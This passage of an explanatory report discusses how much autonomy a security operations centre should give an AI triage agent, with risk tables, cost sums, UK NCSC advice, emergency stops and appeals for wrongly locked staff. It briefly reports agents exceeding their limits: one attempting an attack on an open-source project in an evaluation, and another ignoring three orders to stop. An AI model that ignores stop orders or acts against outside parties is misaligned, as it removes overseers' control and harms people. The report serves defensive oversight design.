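|---|---|---|---|
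| Search logs | There is nothing to undo unless data leaks | The agent reads more about staff than the alert requires | 3 for login and device records, 2 for the contents of messages |
| Close an alert as benign | Yes, if someone notices the mistake | A thief keeps his access | 3 for well-tested types of alert, 2 for the rest |
| Quarantine an email | Yes, within minutes | An urgent message arrives late | 3, with a cap on mass quarantines |
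| Disable an employee's account | Yes, but not the missed payment or deadline | Work stops, or an attacker provokes many locks | 3 for urgent threats to ordinary accounts, with a cap; 2 for administrators and accounts that run automatic jobs |
| Delete data | Often not | The company loses records or evidence | 2 at most |

Quarantining an email is the best candidate for wider autonomy. It usually affects few people, the threat can move quickly, and the recipient can ask for the message back. Deletion is the worst candidate because it is rarely urgent. A SOC can isolate a harmful file at once and delete it only after someone has checked it.

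Closing an alert is easier to undo than disabling an account, because it changes only a ticket that anyone can reopen, but it isn't necessarily safer. An employee who is wrongly locked out will phone the help desk, while an attacker has no reason to report a wrongly closed alert, so that mistake may last for months.

In Chismon's approach, ITPro reports, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person and don't affect a system directly. Closing an alert doesn't directly affect a system either, but it shouldn't count as advice because it removes the case from the analyst's queue.

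A human check can be worth its cost even when the agent is usually right. Suppose a check takes five minutes and costs $5 of an analyst's time, and a missed attack costs $50,000. The agent should then close an alert alone only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate agent, one in every 1,882 alerts it marked benign was an attack. Closing one of those alerts unchecked has an expected cost of about $27, more than five times the cost of the check. In a SOC where only one in 190,000 alerts marked benign is an attack, the expected cost is 26 cents, so the agent should close the alert alone.

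The comparison assumes that the analyst would find the attack. In the first case, checking is still worthwhile if she catches at least a fifth of the attacks, but she may not manage that after hundreds of harmless alerts. On the other hand, an intruder who stays for months could cost far more than $50,000. Either way, a SOC should let an agent close a given type of alert only after people have independently reworked a sample of that type.

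### The UK's interim advice and the emergency stop

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace it. None seems to have appeared yet. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* connects the advice to a government-backed safety assessment in July. Researchers found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent attempted an attack on an open-source software project. The attack failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

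The NCSC's advice starts with how much autonomy an agent needs for its job. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the NCSC distinguishes agents with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and that agents with more freedom need stronger controls. This leaves more room for judgement than the agencies' rule in May about low-risk tasks. The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends naming a person responsible for the agent's operations, monitoring higher-risk activity in real time, and keeping network connections closed unless the agent needs them.

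Reports differ on when an agent needs a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Infosecurity Magazine describes sandboxing as advice for higher-risk deployments, while Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC always wants a sandbox. A SOC's triage agent should have one either way, because it reads text written by attackers and is therefore higher-risk.

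Organisations must also be able to stop an agent immediately. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent ignored three orders to stop, so an emergency stop can't depend on the agent's cooperation. The NCSC mentions cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another action, but commands it has already sent may still finish, and jobs it has scheduled may still run. So the SOC should also revoke the agent's credentials and check for scheduled jobs.

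The analyst on duty needs the authority to stop an agent herself. Harshil Parikh of the security vendor Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". If she has to wake a manager first, the agent could lock another hundred accounts. She should also be able to turn off only its write access, so that it can keep collecting evidence if she still trusts it to.

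### What working SOCs have tested

Some field evidence supports using AI to screen alerts. Ndichu and colleagues give their highest grade to studies from production or the field, which include tests of screening tools with analysts and a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot. Their survey is about alert screening, so it can't establish whether an agent should lock accounts or quarantine mail by itself.

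Among studies of agents, the South Florida study comes closest to testing an arrangement recommended here. It gave an agent read-only access but didn't measure whether the verdicts were right. Sending the highest-risk alerts straight to people worked fairly well in Canale's study, though it used a simulated company rather than a working SOC.

The recommendations to raise autonomy in steps, cap automatic locks and keep an emergency stop rest on judgement, supported by incidents in which agents went wrong. That is enough to justify the emergency stop, which does little harm if it is never used. It is weaker support for a particular level of autonomy, since both too much and too little can let an attack succeed. A SOC can get better evidence by running the agent for a few months without letting it act. The agent records what it would have done, while analysts decide without seeing its answers.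 The SOC can then count the wrongful locks and missed attacks the agent would have caused.

### Appeals, refusals and working without the agent

Even with a well-chosen level of autonomy, an agent will sometimes lock out the wrong person. The six agencies wrote their guidance for the organisations that build and run agents, and it doesn't cover what a locked-out employee can do. She needs a phone number she can find without signing in, answered by someone who can restore her access at any hour the agent is allowed to remove it. If the agent locks her account at 02:10 while she is working abroad and her morning has already begun, an appeal that opens at 09:00 is too late.

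Thieves also phone help desks and claim to be locked out, so the appeal must not give them an easy way in. The person who answers can call back on the number in the personnel file, or ask a colleague who knows the employee to join a video call. Until the check is complete, the company can protect the employee's work in other ways, such as having a colleague release the payment run. Once the company has cleared her, the security record should state that the lock was a mistake, so that the next investigator doesn't count it against her.

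If a quick appeal cuts the cost of a wrongful lock from $2,000 to $500, the threshold for acting also falls, from about 4% to 1%. The SOC could then justify locking out about 100 innocent people for each attack it stops. An employer should therefore set a separate limit on wrongful locks, and reduce the agent's autonomy if the agent exceeds it.

Analysts need to be free to refuse approval. An analyst who can't tell what a request will do should be able to reject it or pass it to a second person without either choice counting against her targets. The SOC also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a suspicious login, the software could end the session and leave the account open, while a request to delete data should expire. The six agencies advise prioritizing reviews of cases in which a person refused an agent's action. These reviews could reveal faults in the agent and would show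 analysts that someone takes their refusals seriously.

Finally, analysts need practice in working without the agent, because an emergency stop is much harder to use if nobody can do the work afterwards. A SOC could switch the agent off for one shift a month and have analysts investigate alerts by hand. Five analysts facing 1,000 alerts a day would reach only about a quarter of them, so the SOC has to decide in advance which alerts come first. The exercise should begin with the emergency stop, and as part of it analysts should search for accounts the agent has locked and jobs it has left unfinished.
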